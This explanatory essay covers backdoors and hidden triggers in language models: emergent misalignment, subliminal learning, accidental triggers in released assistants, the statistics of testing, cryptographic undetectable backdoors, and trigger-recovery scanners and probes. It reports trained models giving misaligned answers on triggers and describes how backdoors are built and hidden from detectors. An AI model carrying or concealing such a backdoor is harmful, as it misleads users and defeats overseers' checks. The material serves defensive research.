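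In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead. The misaligned answers were worse than anything in the training data, which contained only recipes.

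We would expect these results from the Bayesian account, because the ordinary examples were evidence against misbehaving everywhere but not against misbehaving only in contexts involving fish or code. This is a problem for a developer who relies on dilution for safety, because the mixed data made the models look well behaved on the standard questions, and the triggers arose without anyone designing them.

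### Subliminal learning

In the insecure-code data, each bad example was at least visible to an expert. Cloud and colleagues described a case in 2025 in which even an expert would find nothing, and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats their design in three steps:

1. Take a model and give it a standing instruction that it loves cats. This is the teacher.
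2. Have the teacher write sequences of numbers, and discard any output that refers to cats.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. Then ask it 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student names cats more often, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. The size of the effect varies widely. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on datasets designed to pass on a preference without mentioning it. One dataset of 8,747 examples raised the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as the model's favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. Another raised the model's preference for pandas from 13.4% to 30%.

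Keyword searches found nothing suspicious in these datasets, and neither did GPT-4o when the researchers asked it to judge their content. People and language models had already screened the examples for anything related to the target, which makes this result less surprising. But it shows that data can pass both checks and still change a model drastically.

In the number experiments, much of the signal seems to lie in how often the teacher picks each number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this on small models with 160 million parameters. The researchers replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with one drawn at random, preserving only the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. The students still picked up 40% to 92% of the original effect. If the signal lies in frequencies across thousands of rows, reading the rows one at a time will not reveal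 it.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model, although Wang and colleagues cite later work that reports transfer between different models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own. The more worrying finding for hidden responses is that backdoors can also pass from teacher to student this way, according to earlier work cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

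### Failures nobody intended

In the presidents experiment, identical data produced a hidden rule with some random seeds and not with others. D'Amour and colleagues had described a similar problem in 2020. Models that differed only in their random seed did equally well on the usual test data but behaved differently under new conditions. The researchers called this *underspecification*, because the training data and the test don't determine which of several solutions the model will learn, so reading the data more carefully can't show which one it will be.

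In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to the later stages of training, when developers turn a language model into an assistant. The training examples show that the model should do something, such as refuse a request or write code, but rarely show exactly when it should not. Developers assemble the examples from many separate collections, and accidental features of a collection can become triggers for these behaviours.

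Tülu 3, an open assistant whose developers published all its training data, shows how this happens. One collection in that data trains the model to push back against false claims. In about 250 of its examples, the assistant corrects a question that credits someone with an invention they did not make. The trained model rejected questions of this form even when the credit was right, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training models on different mixtures of data. Removing those examples, or adding ones that accepted true claims, reduced the error.

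Tülu 3 tends to answer elaborately worded questions with computer code, even when they don't ask for it. This is another accident of its training data, where the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times and 85% of those uses come from a single programming collection.

Commercial models have similar faults. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Murray and colleagues built an automatic search for such responses and found some in every model they tested, including models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The search concentrates on prompts that cause failures, so its results don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. When the researchers rephrased the prompts, the failures usually still appeared in tens of percent of the answers, so they did not depend on one exact wording.

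OpenAI reported that a chatbot had been rewarded in training for using metaphors about creatures when it played a nerdy character (cited in Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Persona Hierarchy Model*). The habit spread to its other characters, and the chatbot began mentioning goblins in conversations where they did not belong.

### Forecasting the effect of a dataset

Better tools might predict these effects even if a careful reader can't. In the broadest test so far, *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Before seeing a trained model, forecasters had to estimate the probability that a given dataset would make a given misbehaviour clearly more common.

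The usual score for such forecasts is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random case in which the misbehaviour increased above a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when researchers simply asked them for a forecast. A model asked to forecast its own behaviour scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers' own system reached 0.801. In this system, a language model samples the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly the examples push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how common the misbehaviour usually is after fine-tuning and how prone the model was to it before. The test used held-out datasets and models, and the models were stronger than those used to fit the formula. The system has real predictive power but would still miss many cases. It classified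 69.7% of test cases correctly when the misbehaviour had increased in half of them.

Someone also has to tell the forecaster what to look for. A safety team could ask whether a dataset will increase flattery, but to get a warning about the Terminator data, the team would have to ask what happens when the prompt mentions 1984. Chen and colleagues list predicting unknown kinds of misbehaviour as future work. Their datasets consist of ordinary material or contain examples of misbehaviour, so we can't infer from the score of 0.801 how the system would do on bird names or number sequences.

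Wang and colleagues' method does aim at data that look harmless. It averages the internal numbers that an untrained copy of the model produces while reading the dataset, adds that average to the model's calculations as it answers test questions, and checks whether the answers shift. Its results on Qwen3-14B were uneven:

| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
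| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in three of four cases, though it badly underestimated the change for Reagan. It predicted that the preference for New York City would rise, but that preference almost vanished. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added average and took the best result, but someone making a real forecast would not know which result was best.

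Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence that emergent misalignment follows a pattern, and it helps predict which prompts a harmful dataset will affect most if someone already knows the dataset causes harm. The study also found that converting examples between advice and code formats, with the content unchanged, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, so a reader who judged only the content would miss a large part of the effect.

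Other forecasts need some training first. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models on unsafe advice in one field and measured how often unsafe answers appeared in that field and in others. When plotted against each other, the two rates followed nearly the same line across several model families. A line fitted without a given model typically explained 67% of the variation in that model's unsafe answers outside the training field. The corresponding figure for flattery was 94%. A developer could use this to estimate how far a known problem has spread, but only after training the model and choosing the other fields to check.

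Zhao and colleagues tested whether a behaviour stays in the context where the model learned it. They trained 120 models with different standing instructions and compared the model's internal state under each instruction with its default state. The further apart the two states were before training, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to its instruction. The correlation was 0.72 in one base model and 0.59 in the other. So training in an unusual context is more likely to leave a hidden response that testers miss than training in a context close to the default.

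### Small datasets and real training

One objection is that most of these experiments are artificial. Betley and colleagues chose their data carefully and did not mix the 208 bird examples with other data. They did not poison a realistic training process or test whether data filters or backdoor detectors would have caught their datasets. A company that trains an assistant on hundreds of thousands of varied examples might never see a comparable effect.

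The reply counts somewhat against the most dramatic results. It is weaker as an argument that ordinary training is safe, because dilution in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments mostly hid the misalignment without removing it. Their experiments were small too, but the faults in Tülu 3 came from a complete training process with about 940,000 examples. One of the habits Murray and colleagues traced was calling software tools that the model did not have when a problem contained mathematical typesetting. This habit persisted through the later reinforcement learning, in which the model practised on problems with checkable answers.

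The accidental faults in released models, such as denying a correct sum, are also much milder than the laboratory ones, such as adopting a killer robot's goals. Murray and colleagues did not look for inductive backdoors. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that real assistants have unforeseen triggers, but much weaker that these triggers set off dangerous behaviour.

Murray and colleagues could often trace a strange response to particular training examples by starting from the failure and working back to the data. They find this reassuring, since developers can in principle fix a fault whose cause they know. But an engineer who has to list a system's failure modes before anyone uses it must predict failures from the data, and the best forecasts so far work only for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already named.

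## What testing can show about a rare trigger

If nobody can reliably predict a hidden response from the training data, the obvious alternative is to run the trained model on many inputs and look for one. Engineers worked out the statistics of such testing long before language models. The method requires no knowledge of the system's internals, so it works the same way for a valve, a program or a model.

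### The arithmetic of tests without a failure

Suppose a trigger appears in a share p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same supply. Each input lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so all n lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, 1,000 tests give a 63% chance of meeting it, and 3,000 tests give a 95% chance.

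Usually the tester doesn't know the failure rate p and has only a record of n tests without a failure. The formula still helps, because a high failure rate would make that record unlikely. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is almost exactly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. After 3,000 clean tests, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails on at most one input in 1,000. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least one of the tests at least 95% of the time.

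The calculation holds only if the checker recognises every failure. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. A subtle security flaw in a page of working code is harder to detect than gibberish, and running more tests does not help if the checker misses the planted behaviour every time.

### Three billion flight hours

Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10^-9 per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this target from a general goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours, assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider the target reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime would still have about a 10%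 chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They add that the official figure excludes software faults.

By the 3/n rule, a system must run for 3 billion hours without failing to show with 95% confidence that it averages no more than one failure per billion hours. A single test rig running day and night would need about 340,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion about ordinary programs that nobody had sabotaged. They used a stricter requirement, a 10^-9 chance of failure over a 10-hour flight, and calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

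Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet their 10-hour requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs they examined, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

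Taking a majority vote among several separately written programs may make failures rarer, but proving that the versions rarely fail together requires as much testing as proving that one program rarely fails. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than they would have if the failures were independent.

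Testing a system faster than it normally runs helps in some cases. A flight-control computer already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time. But if a system makes one decision a day and a tester can check each decision in a tenth of a second, testing goes much faster than normal use. By Butler and Finelli's formula, if such a system just met their 10-hour requirement, the first failure would take only about 1.3 years of testing to appear, on average. Many uses of language models are closer to this case, and running thousands of copies at once is easy. However, someone has to decide whether each answer is right, a difficulty Butler and Finelli also mention.

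Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the simulation and the checking mattered more than the number of tests. They also wrote that what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, so they had not set a fixed limit. Their original conclusion still stood for the most demanding requirements. IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* it also describes this way of demonstrating ultra-high reliability as very difficult.

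Faults that rarely cause errors are common enough in ordinary software to be a practical problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single user could ignore such a fault, but across 5,000 installations it would cause about one error a year.

### Starting with some confidence

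The 3/n rule takes no account of anything the assessor knew before the tests. Bayesian statistics does, by starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what happens when the assessor starts with no information. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an assessor starts without strong beliefs about a program's reliability, 1,000 hours without failure imply an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing, and a one-in-ten chance that it will run for another 9,000. To expect even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor must already have seen a billion. Starting with strong beliefs shortens the test, but the assessor needs separate evidence for them.

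Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how prior confidence in a driverless car's safety changes the amount of testing it needs. In 2013, US human drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does at least as well takes 275 million fatality-free miles by the 3/n rule. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than a human driver would need 69 million miles, while one who was 10% confident would need 476 million.

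In their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "90% confident that the car meets its target", rather than a probability for every possible failure rate. The calculation then uses whichever prior fits that statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion. In a test without fatalities, that prior puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate just above the one the assessor wants to rule out, where a clean record is least informative.

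Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1. The confident assessor starts at 9 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by only 2.1. The doubtful assessor starts at 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply them by 171. In this example, the odds double with roughly every 64 million fatality-free miles, so the first assessor needs 69 million miles and the second needs 476 million.

So the saving depends on the assessor having good reason for 90% confidence before any road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They do not claim that engineers can verify the learned driving software to the same standard. They also show that, under these assumptions, no amount of testing can justify a claim that the car is safer than the target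 the assessor started with.

For ordinary software, an assessor's prior belief may be that the program has no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) treats careful development and review as evidence for this belief. If an assessor is 99% sure that a program is free of faults, the chance that it ever fails is at most 1%, however long it runs. Littlewood and Strigini favour this approach in their 2011 paper because good development practice is evidence that faults are absent, but does not by itself imply any particular failure rate. An assessor can't claim that a language model is free of faults, because it makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. They could try to claim only that the model has no backdoor, but the evidence would have to come from control over its data and training.

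### While use resembles the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Engineers describe real use with an *operational profile*, which gives the frequency of each kind of input. A tester who draws inputs according to the profile meets each fault about as often as users will. The same program has a different failure rate under a different profile. Littlewood and Strigini note, for example, that the reliability of operating systems differs greatly from one site to another.

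The billing program that mishandles leap years would pass 1,000 daily tests in a row if they started on 1 March after a leap year. The 3/n rule would then put its failure rate at no more than 0.3% of days, which is correct, since the program fails on one day in 1,461. But that bound applies to the average over all days, and the program is certain to fail on 29 February.

Mechanical engineers can often allow for such differences with a safety margin, by testing a vessel at a higher pressure than it will ever hold. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than excessive measurable stress. Testers had no "stronger" version of 29 February that would have exposed the fault earlier.

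Zhao and colleagues calculated how a change of profile affects the amount of testing needed. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, and its maker wants to use it in another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% certain, the car needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is more than twice the original test, because the assessor's strong prior belief applied only to the first city.

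Even within one city, the conditions behind such a claim can be narrow. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, assume that every input comes from a stable profile and a fixed "slice" of operation. One such slice is a car with a certain software version at a city junction with traffic lights, on a dry day and within a certain speed range. Driving through the same junction slightly above that range belongs to another slice. They also found that records which count failures without identifying their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. In such a log for a language model, a needless refusal and a harmful command would each count as one failure.

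A deliberate trigger breaks the assumption more completely than a new city does. The chance that an input contains the trigger is close to zero during testing, but it rises to one when someone who knows the trigger decides to use it. A developer might run 3 million tests drawn from real conversations, see no failure, and correctly conclude that at most one ordinary conversation in a million goes wrong. An attacker who types the trigger will still get the planted response almost every time. The tests can't show how often attackers will do this, because that depends on their decisions.

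An attacker can supply the trigger without being a user of the model, because an agent may read web pages or files written by strangers. A profile based on what users type would leave that text out.

### Searching for the trigger

A tester could try every possible trigger instead of sampling from ordinary use. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about the size of the one Souly and colleagues drew their gibberish from, and the tester can run a million tests a second.

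| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 4 × 10^10 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 8 × 10^15 | 250 years |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 51 million years |

On average, the tester would find a three-token trigger halfway through the search, after about 125 years. Random sampling of ordinary text would do no better unless the phrase were common.

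With the same numbers, a clean record barely changes a Bayesian assessor's mind. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor with a random three-token trigger, and the model then passes a million tests, each with a different three-token string. A backdoored model would pass them all with a probability of about 0.9999999999, and a clean model would be certain to. The assessor's probability of a backdoor therefore falls only from 0.01 to about 0.009999999999. Road tests of driverless cars are more informative, because an unsafe car eventually has accidents on ordinary roads.

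These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty, partly because they assume that only the exact trigger works. If a trigger also worked with any two of its three tokens in place, about 600,000 strings would set it off, and a tester trying random strings at the same speed would hit one in less than four hours on average. In one of Souly and colleagues' Llama models, one in fourteen phrases similar to the trigger activated it. If the same share of these near matches worked, the search would take about two days. This estimate is rough, because their similar phrases may have differed from the trigger in other ways.

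Testers can therefore use near matches to rule out an imprecise trigger of a given length. But most of the backdoors Souly and colleagues measured were fairly precise, and further clean training made one of them more precise. An attacker who wants to avoid discovery also has good reason to prefer a precise trigger.

Adversarial testers use the result of each test to choose the next. If a model's output shifted slightly whenever one token of the trigger was in place, they could find the tokens one at a time. That would take at most 600,000 tests instead of 8 × 10^15, or less than a second at the speed in the table. This would not work on the toy unit with a threshold, because its output stays at exactly zero until the whole trigger is present. How much real models' outputs reveal about part of a trigger is an empirical question. Researchers have built methods that reconstruct some triggers,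 but a cryptographic proof shows that some backdoors cannot be found by any feasible search that only queries the model.

Adversarial testers can also use what they know about people. An attacker may pick a meaningful phrase, and if the trigger is three words from a list of 10,000 common ones, there are only 10^12 possibilities, which take less than 12 days to try. The trigger that gave Betley and colleagues' model the goals of the bad Terminator was a year, and a tester could try every year from 1900 to 2100 in 201 prompts. It would be harder to think of trying years, and to ask a question whose answer reveals the change.

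A successful search proves that the model has a fault and shows what it is, which no failure rate can do. If the search finds nothing, that is evidence that the model has no trigger of the kinds the search would have found. It does not put a bound such as 3/n on the failure rate, because the tester did not draw the inputs from any profile of use.

### Rare failures and unreachable ones

Ordinary statistical testing is still useful, because most users are not attackers and many hidden responses arise by accident. For example, Tülu 3 tends to reject true claims about inventors. This failure would appear in a large enough sample of real questions, as often as people ask about inventors. For failures like this, the 3/n bound is valid as long as people keep asking similar questions and the checker recognises a wrong answer.

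*AI demands unprecedented reliability*, an opinion post, argues that a perfect record is necessary but not sufficient for trusting AI, because the situations observed so far are a tiny part of those it will meet. A perfect record is indeed not sufficient whenever use may change, but requiring one is too strict, because a record with a few failures can still support a useful bound on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to include fatal accidents for this reason, although each accident greatly increases the mileage required.

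A failure is *rare* if it has a small but definite probability p in ordinary use. Testers have a 95% chance of finding it if they run about 3/p tests, and if they can't run that many, they at least know how often users might encounter it. A failure is *unreachable by testing* if no feasible number of tests is likely to produce it, yet someone who knows the trigger can produce it at will. An exact trigger of three random tokens is unreachable. Even if people typed a billion random three-token strings a day, they would hit it by accident about once in 22,000 years. Almost all of the danger comes from people who know the trigger, so a low probability in ordinary use doesn't show that the model is safe.

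Whether a failure can be found depends partly on who is testing. Someone who can only send prompts may be unable to find a trigger made of rare tokens, while someone who can examine the model's parameters may be able to. Anyone who thinks of trying dates can find a trigger like the year 1984.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 benchmark questions without a single harmful response. If the checker catches every harmful answer, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the model responds harmfully to at most 0.03% of questions chosen in the same way. At 10 million such questions a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 harmful answers a day. The bound applies to actual users only if the benchmark resembles what they ask, which is often doubtful because benchmark authors tend to choose questions for their difficulty or subject. The result gives almost no evidence about whether somebody planted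 a backdoor, because a model with a well-made backdoor would have passed too.

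## Looking inside a model for a hidden response

Someone with a model's parameters can send it prompts, but can also follow its calculation stage by stage, compute gradients and examine the weights. In the toy model with one extra unit, examining the weights would be enough to find the trigger, because the weight of 10 on the trigger feature stands out. A large model has billions of weights, so auditors need methods for searching them. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would defeat every such method.

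*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers a model that does well on the bank's test data, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the model from an honestly trained one. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

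### A backdoor behind a digital signature

The simpler of their two constructions defeats anyone who can only query the model. It uses digital signatures, which software companies attach to updates to prove where they come from. The owner of a signing key can produce a string, the signature, that fits one particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the signing key. The company builds the backdoor like this:

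1. It generates the two keys and keeps the signing key secret.
2. It treats each application as a message plus some space where a signature could go.
3. It adds a signature check to the classifier, which runs alongside the ordinary calculation.
4. If the check fails, the model gives its ordinary answer. If the check succeeds, the model gives the answer the company wants.
5. To get a loan approved, the company signs the message and writes the signature into the remaining space.

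Ordinary applications don't contain valid signatures, so the backdoored model treats them as the original did. To find a single input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. At a common security level, forging a signature takes about 2^128 attempts, or 10^25 years at a million attempts a second. A wrong guess doesn't reveal how close it was, so basing each guess on the results of earlier ones doesn't speed up the search.

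A bank that had collected many triggered applications still could not make a new one. It might notice the backdoor by reading the network, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check there. Even then, the bank could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

Their other construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes

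score = Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input and a positive score means approval. The training program draws the vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random and never changes them. It learns only the weights wᵢ from the data.

A dishonest trainer runs the same program on the same data but draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret key to any input raises every gᵢ · x by nearly a whole number plus one half. A cosine repeats after each full turn and changes sign after half a turn, so every term in the sum changes sign. The score then changes sign too, reversing the model's decision.

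An inspector could detect the backdoor by telling the two distributions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of that problem for encryption that should resist attacks by quantum computers. A similar backdoor works in neural networks with one layer of the max(0, …) units used in the toy model. The proof that this second backdoor is hard to detect assumes that nobody can efficiently find a tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

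This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature one, because anyone who sees both a triggered application and the original can subtract one from the other to get the key.

The bank might demand proof that the company ran the right program on the right data, but this would not help unless the bank also controlled the random numbers the program used. It could instead try to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, by making several copies of each application, adding random noise to each copy, and averaging the model's answers. This cancels the effect of small alterations, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to respond to larger ones. More training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but further gradient steps never change it.

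In these proofs, a malicious trainer designs the network or draws its random numbers, while someone who slips 250 documents into the training data does neither. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably fail their stricter test, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces. But the inspector in that test also has the training data, which an auditor of a finished model often lacks.

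The proof about weights doesn't extend to language models either. Training a language model changes all its parameters over many steps, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the initial random numbers could survive this training. So nobody has proved that a few poisoned documents can produce an undetectable backdoor in a language model. Experiments are needed to measure how well inspection finds the backdoors that such documents do produce.

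### Recovering the trigger

Finding the trigger would be the best outcome for an auditor, because anyone could then use it to confirm the backdoor. *ToxScreen* tests whether an auditor can find the trigger in about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditor has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests or labelling harmful text as safe, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

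The most successful method was a crude search in which the researchers inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the planted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers added the planted trigger to the candidate list themselves and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. Their result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it in the right place. Vocabularies are small enough that an auditor without this help could still try every token individually, but that search would not include triggers of several words.

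Gradient-based methods, which might have found longer triggers, never recovered one. A typical method starts with an arbitrary string of five tokens. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer, tests the promising ones, and repeats this up to 300 times. The search usually ended with a *jailbreak*, a string that gets past a model's refusals whether or not the model has a backdoor. Many strings can do this, and nothing in the search favors the planted one. A precise trigger may also provide no useful gradient to guide the search, as with the toy unit.

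Jailbreaks also produced false leads in the simple ranking. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median non-trigger candidate still produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In a smaller Qwen model, the real trigger ranked only 345th. The researchers could remove most of these false leads by also measuring how strongly the input affects the parameters' influence on the behaviour. Planted triggers sharply reduced this quantity, while most jailbreaks did not.

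Some poisoned models had side effects that could alert an auditor. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed from those of matched clean models by up to 10 percentage points. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered the scores, and backdoors that changed the model's tone raised them. Average scores over four tests stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean models' averages. An auditor would need the matched clean model to detect these differences.

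*ToxScreen* predicts that the most dangerous triggers, unlike its own, will depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which a few tokens can't describe. Even a simpler semantic trigger was hard to pin down. A model trained to respond to several phrases for one US politician also responded to the names of other politicians, up to 97% of the time. An auditor could more easily discover that this model had a backdoor than work out which trigger the attacker had planted.

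The researchers also tried to hide their own backdoors by penalising any change in how the model processed ordinary inputs. Tone-changing backdoors still succeeded about 68% of the time, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the penalty ruined. Success for backdoors that removed refusals fell from about 39% to 9%. Hiding a backdoor can make it less effective, but the size of the loss depends on the behaviour.

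### A scanner that needs no target behaviour

*ToxScreen*'s auditor knows what behaviour to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works without that knowledge. It needs the model's files and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

The scanner works because language models memorise some of their training data. Microsoft found that backdoored models are especially likely to reproduce their poisoned examples when prompted with the special markers that structure a chat. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) reports that such prompts can often extract a whole poisoned example, including the trigger and the planted answer. The scanner collects this text and picks out suspicious fragments.

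The scanner then tests how the model reacts to each fragment. *Attention* is the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input affects the next token, and a trigger tends to capture it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. A trigger also makes the output much less random, because it leads the model to one planted answer. Part of a trigger is often enough to produce that answer, so the scanner doesn't have to recover every token.

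The last point has some independent support. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Souly and colleagues' backdoors were fairly precise, and an attacker could make a backdoor more precise by training the model on near misses.

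According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted answer and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are good results, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters.

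A fixed answer also makes detection easier. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when a trigger produces varied output, such as insecure code that differs with each request. An attacker who wanted a coding agent to do damage would probably choose a trigger of this kind.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked whether a different kind of backdoor, triggered by an obsessive way of talking about a fictional franchise, leaks its training data. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. That text would not have activated the backdoor, because it mentioned the franchise in an ordinary tone. This is not a full test of the scanner, which prompts models with chat markers, but it suggests that memorisation is a weak clue when the trigger is a manner of speaking.

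In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a meaningful trigger, such as a particular year. They looked for changes to the model's internal numbers that would produce the action, then compared those changes with features they could interpret. They recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A scanner that catches every backdoor can still be useless if it raises too many false alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) flagged all three backdoored models as backdoored in its first trial, but it also marked all five clean models as suspicious.

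### Probes on the internal calculation

Another approach is to wait for the trigger and watch what happens inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula that turns these into a score. To build one, a researcher can record the activations for two groups of examples, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

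In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied probes to their sleeper-agent models, which they had deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes scored above 99% at separating triggered prompts from clean ones on AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 50%. Chen and colleagues used the same measure for their forecasts of misbehaviour. Some of the probes worked even though the examples used to build them contained no information about the trigger.

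Later tests went much worse. Mahmoud and colleagues replicated the probe using 50 general yes-or-no questions about aligned and misaligned behaviour, and tested it on backdoors in six models from three families. The AUROC of two versions ranged from 40% to 74%. Their backdoors were more varied than Anthropic's, and one only made the model mislabel the tone of a review. A probe for misaligned behaviour may detect little when the model is only making a classification error.

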